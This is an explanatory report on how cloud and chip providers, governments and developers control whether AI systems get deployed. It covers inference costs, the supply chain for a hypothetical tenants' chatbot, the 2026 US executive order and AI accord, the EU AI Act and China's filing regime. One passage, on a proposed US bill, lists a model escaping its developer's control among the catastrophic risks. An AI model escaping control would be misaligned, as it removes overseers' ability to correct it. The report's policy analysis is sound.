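# Cloud and compute providers as gatekeepers of AI deployment

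## What does it take to put an AI system into use, and who can stop it?

Cloud and compute providers own large stocks of computing hardware and rent it to others. They supply AI developers with compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) needed to train AI models and then run them. The largest are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Younger firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius concentrate on AI work. Many AI developers rent some or all of their machines. Deployment, which means making a trained system available to users inside or outside the company that built it, therefore tends to need the cooperation of several other businesses, and some of them can stop it by refusing. Governments also make rules about AI, so it matters whose decision counts when a system is launched or shut down.

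### Training ends, inference goes on

Developers build a model in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of chips work together to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The run produces a file containing these parameters. Answering even one user's question requires chips to load the parameters and calculate a reply, a process engineers call inference. Because inference continues for as long as the service is open, whoever supplies the chips can shut down a chatbot at any time, even long after training ends.

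Training and inference also differ in where they can happen. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of compute providers as a channel for AI regulation, notes that training a large system takes chips housed in one place, which has pushed much AI work into very large facilities. But a developer can spread inference over many sites, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out, and the chips that trained a model can later run many copies of it at once. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has put the number in the millions.

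Gartner, a market research firm, expects inference to overtake training in 2026 as a use of rented AI infrastructure. It forecasts that customers will spend about 42 billion dollars on this infrastructure during the year, with 23.3 billion going to inference and 19 billion to training, according to *La inferencia de IA ya gasta más que el entrenamiento* (2026) on the Spanish technology site Xataka. The split can be quite different for a single developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Anthropic's 2025 compute cost about 4.1 billion dollars for research and training and 2.7 billion for inference. The inference figure is rough because Epoch applies a 40 per cent gross margin from press reports to 4.5 billion dollars of revenue and treats all the remaining cost as inference.

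Developers have also found that a model often does better when it spends more compute on each answer, for instance by reasoning at greater length. Ord offers a rule of thumb for the trade, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective scale = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations runs with 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference compute, the rule puts it close to a model trained with 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord warns that many techniques stop improving performance well before such multiples, though he also thinks developers are quickly pushing those limits back. Where extra inference compute does substitute for training compute, a deployer needs more hardware per user and so depends more on whoever owns it. But the deployer can choose among providers, because inference does not have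 to run in one building.

### One chatbot on its way to a user

A hypothetical company of forty people wants to offer a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing law. It plans to use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

The chip supplier, most often Nvidia, is far upstream, and the company deploying the AI system will probably never deal with it. The supplier can stop a deployment by not selling chips, either by choice or because a government forbids the sale. It has less control once the chips are in someone else's building, but it keeps some because the chips need software. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) lists platforms such as CUDA, Nvidia's programming layer, among the things that infrastructure developers supply. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), an Atlantic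 Council paper on trust in cloud computing, records that Nvidia has also bought stakes in Lambda and CoreWeave, which rent out its chips.

The data-centre operator comes next, providing the building, electricity and cooling. Training can require hundreds of megawatts of power, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and inference adds a constant load. The operator and the cloud company are often the same firm, but the chain can be longer. Brackett describes a deal under which Google uses CoreWeave's capacity to deliver compute to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In such an arrangement, the developer depends on a company with which it may have no contract.

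Our forty people would more likely deal with an infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provider, which rents out servers, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. They open an account, copy the model onto rented machines and start answering questions. The provider can close that account, but it has limited information about what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues find that providers hold billing records and basic data on hardware use, probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure the compute a customer consumes. When they wrote, providers could not learn finer details, such as which data went into a model, without looking inside the customer's code and data. An IaaS provider could therefore notice a busy chatbot without knowing that it gives advice on evictions. Customers may also find it harder to leave because the bundled services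 of the big clouds create lock-in, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

Instead of renting servers, the company might buy from a managed model platform, a cloud service that offers ready-to-use models from several developers. Amazon Bedrock is one, and it offers Anthropic's models. The company sends text to the platform and gets text back. Heim and colleagues don't count such services as compute providers, because the customer never touches the hardware. But a platform has more power to stop a chatbot than an IaaS provider does, because it can drop a model as well as a customer, and everyone who built on that model there would lose it at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, model developers may lack operational control over compute that a cloud partner runs for them, and so be unable to shift it to their own research.

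If the company uses an open-weight model, it also depends, at least for the first download, on a model hub such as Hugging Face, where developers publish model files. The hub can delete the files, which blocks new downloads from it. Existing copies keep working unless they run on the hub's own servers.

A reseller or gateway may sit between the model and the application, buying access to many models and selling it through one account. It can also cut the company off, but it provides little that the company could not get elsewhere, and switching may take only a few changed lines of code. Apple's and Google's app stores come last. If both removed the chatbot, it would lose many of its users, but the service would still run, and tenants could reach it through a web browser.

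A company can also shorten this chain by acting as its own host, with a machine on its own premises, as *Identifying the Supply Chain* notes. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of open-weight models on ordinary computers, which, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), takes inference out of the cloud and away from the monitoring that happens there. This might be enough for a tenants' helpline with a few hundred users, but it would not be for a service with millions. Ord's argument also suggests that open-weight models will lose some of their appeal if good answers come to need heavy inference that users must pay for.

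### Three kinds of permission

Permission to deploy an AI system can be legal, contractual, or technical. Legal permission means the law allows the deployment. Contractual permission means a supplier agrees to host it, normally on condition that the customer obeys an acceptable use policy, the contract terms that list prohibited uses. Technical permission means the hardware and accounts needed to run the system are available.

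Suppose the tenants' chatbot launches in a country where anyone may give advice on housing law. Its cloud host bars individual legal advice that no lawyer has reviewed, and the company employs no lawyer. Nobody at the host notices for a month, during which the chatbot has legal and technical permission but not contractual permission. Then the host closes the account. A second host has no such rule and signs a contract at once, but it has no AI chips free until spring, so the chatbot has legal and contractual permission but can't run. It returns in spring. In summer the legislature passes a law that requires a licence for automated legal advice, and the company does not apply for one. The second host doesn't know about this, and the chatbot keeps answering questions without legal permission.

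In this story, the host can refuse to run the chatbot and shut it off within minutes because it controls the account. Its refusal applies only to its own machines. The new law applies to every host in the government's territory, but it has no effect on the chatbot until somebody enforces it, perhaps by fining the company or ordering the host to shut the account. Governments and providers are in dispute over "practical permission", which is whatever determines whether a system can run today. It consists of contractual and technical permission, plus the parts of the law that somebody enforces.

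### Gatekeepers and regulatory intermediaries

Legal scholars had a theory of this sort of refusal well before AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit or profit from a wrong but could have prevented it, such as the accountant of a fraudulent company. He used "gatekeeper liability" for the type imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, rather than by reporting it as a whistle-blower would. His theory concerns misconduct and duties imposed by the state, but a cloud host can use the same power to drop a lawful chatbot because its managers dislike the publicity. In discussions of AI infrastructure, "gatekeeper" usually means a private party that can prevent conduct by withholding a service the conduct needs, whether or not the conduct is wrongful or the law requires the refusal.

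That power depends on which side needs the other more. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on the ethics of gatekeeping, points out that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. An auditor who refuses to sign may lose the client to another auditor. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, contrasts such gatekeepers with the "enforcer-firm", a large company, such as an oil major or a bank, which US agencies require to police its own suppliers and partners. The enforcer-firm is usually the customer, or at least an indispensable partner, and its main sanction is to stop doing business with the other side. Compute providers can be in either position. CoreWeave earned 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, according to Brackett, and could hardly afford to turn Microsoft away, whereas a hyperscaler would lose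 very little by turning away a forty-person company.

A regulatory intermediary is a private party that a regulator uses to check or enforce rules on others. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) adds this party to the usual model of a rule-maker and a rule-taker, making a chain of regulator, intermediary and target. Airlines are one example, since governments require them to check passengers' identities and to deny boarding in certain circumstances. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do similar work for AI by securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules, for example by refusing to deploy an unlicensed model. The proposal fits training better than inference. Training has a few large customers whom a provider can identify, while inference consists of many small requests, often generated by software.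 Ansari (2026) stresses this difference in *Beyond Training*. He rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. He adds that these mechanisms are ready only for cooperative deployers and users with modest skills, and so not for the people an enforcer would most want to stop.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that practical permission to deploy AI is moving from governments to the owners of infrastructure. This is true only if governments held that permission in the first place and the owners now use it on their own judgement. There are at least three other ways to read the same events.

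Governments may never have held a general power to approve AI systems before they go into use. The best-known AI rules of recent years are based on training compute: the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Ansari finds that these thresholds attach no duty to inference, though his survey covers only compute thresholds, and a state can still ban particular uses by other means. A duty to report a training run is much weaker than a requirement to get a licence before opening a chatbot. If no such licence was required, cloud and compute providers did not take their control over deployment from governments.

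Another reading is that governments now act through cloud and compute providers. If the host of the tenants' chatbot had acted because a minister telephoned, users would have seen the same thing as when it enforced its own terms. According to *The New Gatekeepers*, US agencies have used rules, guidance documents and court orders to make firms write inspection rights into their contracts, so a clause that looks like private policy may have begun as a government demand. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the government and the provider want different things, because those cases show which of them gives way.

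Model developers may also decide whether a system is deployed. When a developer keeps its model's parameters private, a cloud platform can drop the model but cannot offer it against the developer's wishes. Epoch AI now tracks the ownership and use of chips separately. It had already published data on ownership when it released *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Sometimes, however, the developer and the owner are the same company. Google trains its own models, runs them in its own data centres and sells them through its own cloud, so when it withdraws one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so as the developer or as the cloud provider.

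## Did governments ever decide which AI systems may be deployed?

In the United States and the European Union, developers have generally been free to launch a general-purpose AI system without government approval. Both require approval for certain products, such as medical devices, whether or not they contain AI, and both have recently found ways to slow or stop a powerful model. In China, regulators review chatbots before the public may use them. The idea that the power to permit AI systems has moved from governments to cloud providers therefore assumes a power that governments outside China mostly did not have, though a good deal depends on what the system is for.

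### Medical devices and driverless cars

American regulators approve AI when it goes into a product that needs approval anyway. The main example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. A company that sells software for spotting tumours on scans usually has to show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices. Selling one without the required authorisation is illegal, no matter whose servers run the software.

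The duty to get FDA clearance depends on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker presents it for. A developer can offer a general chatbot without clearance even though many people will ask it about a lump they have found. In 2016 Congress also exempted some software from FDA regulation, including certain tools that advise doctors and let them check the basis for the advice.

States approve some uses too. California requires a permit to run driverless cars on public roads. In October 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, which had to stop running cars there without a safety driver. That is about as much control as any government has had over an AI deployment. No agency had similar power over the language models released in the same years, because their developers did not sell them for any one regulated purpose.

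### The order of 2 June 2026

Federal officials relied mostly on agreements with the developers of those models. President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments from large companies in 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump rescinded Biden's reporting requirement for developers on his first day in office, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, continued to examine models by agreement with their developers. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, reports that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can test their capabilities thoroughly.

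Trump's administration became more interested in such testing as models got better at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners before any wider release so they could strengthen their defences. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that the president then put off signing an order on the subject because he thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

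The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary review. Officials develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask for this decision while still building the model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

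The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, although several news reports describe them as a period before public release. The public could wait much longer than 30 days, because the order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage may last.

Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This stops officials from using this part of the order as the basis for a licence, which is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing described in a National Law Review analysis. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, and in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Section 5 also prevents anyone from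 enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer who believed that officials were running a disguised licensing scheme would have to sue under another law.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. On 4 August officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but that its thresholds and the identities of the trusted partners stayed private. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations,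 a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the framework evenly.

### Was OpenAI asked or ordered to hold back GPT-5.6?

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, before the framework existed. On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a preview to around 20 companies (*OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, Axios,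 2026).

Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the list of participants. Axios wrote that the government approved the companies' participation. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentions only that the company shared the participants with the government. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. Meanwhile, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

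OpenAI has consistently called the arrangement voluntary. It said in its announcement that it limited the preview at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said OpenAI had received a "green light" for the full launch, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on timing and scope. None of the published accounts mentions a formal order.

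Other reports suggest that the government pressured OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* gives a second-hand account from unnamed sources, who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies. Axios reported a milder version, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Even this version implies that the model needed approval, and Lutnick's department had just acted against Anthropic for releasing a model it considered dangerous.

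A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. Most likely, officials asked and OpenAI agreed, knowing that a refusal might bring an order. Whether the Commerce Department would have issued one is unknown.

Critics think the difference between asking and ordering matters less than it seems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Fortune that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". They have a point about procedure, because an ordinary licence comes with published criteria and usually some way to appeal, and OpenAI had neither. But an informal system is easier to defy than a statutory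 one, at least for a company willing to risk a conflict with the government. Nobody has yet tested what happens when a developer refuses such a request.

The cloud companies that run OpenAI's models play no part in any of these accounts. Officials went to OpenAI, which limited access through its own programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. Forlini notes that Google announced on 21 July that it had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Washington had more influence over the launch of frontier models in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was losing this power to private companies.

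### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Each company promises controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee these measures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

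The accord does not require anybody's consent before a company releases a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. On legislation, Crowell & Moring find only a remark that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is still no penalty for breaking these promises. They also leave out much of the infrastructure, because Google and Nvidia signed but the other two main hyperscalers, Amazon and Microsoft, did not.

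Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require audits, evaluations before deployment, or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules. Some states have passed their own laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Under such laws, developers must disclose information or submit to checks, but they don't need a state's approval to launch.

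A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would give the government only a limited power to block AI models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under a licensing system, the developer would instead have to prove its case before launch.

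The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and may pass stronger legislation with some Republican support, but that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

### Why the EU's AI Act is not a general licence

The EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to screen job applicants, score people's credit or mark exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity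 and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

In most cases the provider does this check itself, as the Act prescribes for the listed uses outside biometrics. Some biometric systems need a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has accredited to test products. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's existing procedure, so a hospital scanner goes to a notified body if the medical device rules already require one. Regulators can inspect the paperwork afterwards and order a non-compliant system off the market, but they don't normally decide on each system before its launch.

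The high-risk duties have also been delayed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Many deployments will never be subject to these duties. The tenants' chatbot from the previous section, for example, would probably count as an ordinary system that mainly has to tell users they are talking to a machine.

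General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it and reduce the dangers. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the training-compute threshold, or of learning that it will, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply.

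Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 93 it may request that a provider comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The word in the Act is "request", which OpenAI also used about the White House, but a provider that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore end a deployment across 27 countries, and its power is more clearly defined than anything in the American arrangements. A model is still lawful on the day of its release if the provider has met its duties, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene.

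### China's security assessment and filing

China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators interpret this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the process with its provincial offices.

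A company first tests its own model or pays someone else to. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists what to check, including whether the model produces content that threatens state power or discriminates against groups. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, from which testers draw at least 1,000. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Testers use a separate set of questions to check that the model refuses what it should and doesn't turn down too many harmless requests. The company sends the results to the provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the case to the CAC.

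Under Chinese law a filing, unlike a licence, only puts a service on record, but in practice companies wait for it before opening a service to the public. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, when the first group of services completed the process. By the end of 2024 the CAC had completed filings for 302 generative AI services. An application that only calls a filed model needs a lighter registration with the local office, so developers of small products have a strong reason to build on models that regulators have already accepted.

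The rule does not apply to companies that use generative AI only internally, or to research that never reaches the public. But the Chinese state has the legal power to decide which public chatbots may be deployed, a power that American and European governments mostly never claimed. It had this power before any question arose of cloud providers taking it over.

| Jurisdiction and measure | Who decides | Before or after release | Binding or voluntary |
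|---|---|---|---|
| US: medical devices containing AI | FDA | Before | Binding |
| US: frontier model review (order of 2 June 2026) | The developer decides whether to take part; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Before | Voluntary |
| US: staged release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | Before general release | Voluntary in form, under pressure |
| US: accord of 29 September 2026 | The companies, with auditors of their choice | Before and after | Voluntary |
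| EU: high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself; a notified body in some cases | Before, with inspection afterwards | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU: general-purpose models | European Commission | Mainly after | Binding, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| China: public generative AI services | CAC and its provincial offices | Before | Binding |

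## How dependent are AI developers on a few cloud and chip companies?

A cloud company's refusal matters most when the developer has no other supplier. Three companies take about 61 per cent of the world's spending on rented cloud infrastructure, and five own about 71 per cent of the computing power in AI chips. Both figures suggest that alternatives are scarce, but they measure different things, and the largest developers have signed up new suppliers in 2026.

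### Who earns the cloud revenue and who owns the chips

In the third quarter of 2026, customers spent $167.7 billion on rented infrastructure, the platforms that run on it, and private clouds hosted by a provider. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports this figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Amazon Web Services had 26 per cent of the spending, Microsoft Azure 19 and Google Cloud 16. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 per cent each, SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2 each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

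A year earlier the big three had 63 per cent, and Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) described their share as rising by about a point a year. Synergy now thinks that the rapid growth of neoclouds, specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave, is eroding the share of many established providers. But the two-point fall is smaller than the difference between research firms' estimates. For the last quarter of 2025, the three companies' shares add up to 63 per cent in Synergy's figures, reported in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, and to 66 per cent in those of the rival research firm Omdia, reported in TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026).

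The best public estimates of who owns AI chips come from Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Owners* measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, which it designs itself. The estimates are based on company disclosures, analysts' work and press reports, and they exclude chips smuggled into China.

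Google is first in chips but third in cloud revenue. It uses much of its hardware for its own models, search and advertising, none of which bring in cloud revenue. Meta has a large fleet of chips and no cloud division. Anthropic owns very little hardware but has 2 per cent of the cloud market from selling access to its models. Microsoft earns some cloud revenue on chips that it rents from neoclouds and rents out again. Cloud revenue also includes storage, databases and ordinary servers, and Synergy estimates that AI services make up only about a third of it.

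Chip ownership is a better guide than cloud revenue to which companies could refuse to supply a large AI developer, because large developers need chips in bulk. Cloud revenue is the better guide for small companies, which tend to buy AI from whichever cloud provider already holds their data.

Ownership of AI hardware may be starting to spread beyond the hyperscalers. They bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Their share was 56 per cent, down from about 69 per cent a year earlier, as implied by the article's growth rates. Sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises nearly tripled over the year. But these figures exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the hyperscalers'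 share of all new compute is probably higher.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Epoch AI estimates, with wide margins of error, that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

Anthropic disclosed the terms of its main deals in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a public share sale. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more on certain conditions. It also cites Bloomberg's estimate that Amazon's economic stake is roughly 9 per cent. Google agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion, according to press reports at the time. In November 2025, Microsoft had promised up to $5 billion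 and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

Much more money will flow the other way. The SpaceX figure below comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's spending commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Through 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
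| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Not given in press reports |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It also expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and other providers, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would leave well over $200 billion for other contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would put heavy pressure on its margins.

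Anthropic's suppliers have little formal say in how it is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class N shares, which belong mainly to "strategic business partners", carry no votes except where the law requires them. A company controlled by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust will choose most of the directors. Amazon therefore can't use its shares to stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Any power it has to do so comes from its data centres and its Bedrock platform.

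That second source of power has grown. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The share had already reached 47 per cent in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The cloud providers bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic's fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. That increase equals about a third of its sales through the three clouds in the first half of 2026, although some of the money went to other partners. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models.

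Cloud providers would also lose from a break with an AI developer. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that some press reports gave Anthropic before its listing, Amazon's stake in the company would be worth well over $100 billion. A break would put that stake at risk and lose Amazon the revenue from its largest AI customer. Amazon is therefore unlikely to refuse service on a whim, but these incentives would not protect Anthropic if Amazon faced a legal order or a serious scandal.

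Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. It then kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, which it gave up when the companies renewed their partnership in October 2025. Under the new terms, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI has raised a lot of money since, so Microsoft's share is probably smaller now.

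The October terms also gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and kept Azure as the only outside cloud that could sell OpenAI's models through a programming interface (API). Azure no longer has that exclusivity, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on both Azure and Amazon Bedrock in September 2026. Epoch AI reports that before 2026 OpenAI booked only 20 per cent of the revenue from models that Microsoft sold and did not pay for the compute, whereas Anthropic books all the revenue from its cloud sales and pays for the compute as well as a share to the cloud provider.

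### What makes it easier to leave

Developers reduce their dependence mainly by using several suppliers at once. Anthropic runs Claude on chips designed by Amazon and Google, and its SpaceX contracts give it Nvidia chips too. It has therefore already done much of the difficult engineering needed to move between chip types. An Anthropic executive quoted by Techopedia said the company would ramp up Claude inference on Colossus, the SpaceX data centre in Memphis built to train Grok, a rival to Claude. SpaceX began selling cloud services only this year.

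Finding enough replacement capacity is a harder problem. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's AI division was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what Anthropic used. If Amazon or Google had cut Anthropic off then, and Anthropic had lost more than half of its compute, SpaceX could not have filled the gap even by handing over every chip it used for AI. Epoch AI finds that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, but other customers are already using the rest.

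Specialist AI clouds, or neoclouds, give AI developers more providers to choose from. Nine of them were among the world's 40 largest cloud providers in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). They also get new hardware early. CoreWeave and Nebius were receiving Nvidia's latest Vera Rubin systems in the autumn, along with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge, so there may be fewer of them in a few years.

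Some developers want their own data centres. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York, to be built with the neocloud Fluidstack. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. A developer that owns its chips no longer needs a cloud provider's consent to keep running them, but it still needs electricity, a building and often a lender. Epoch AI notes that companies sometimes share ownership of data centres with outside investors or pledge the hardware as collateral.

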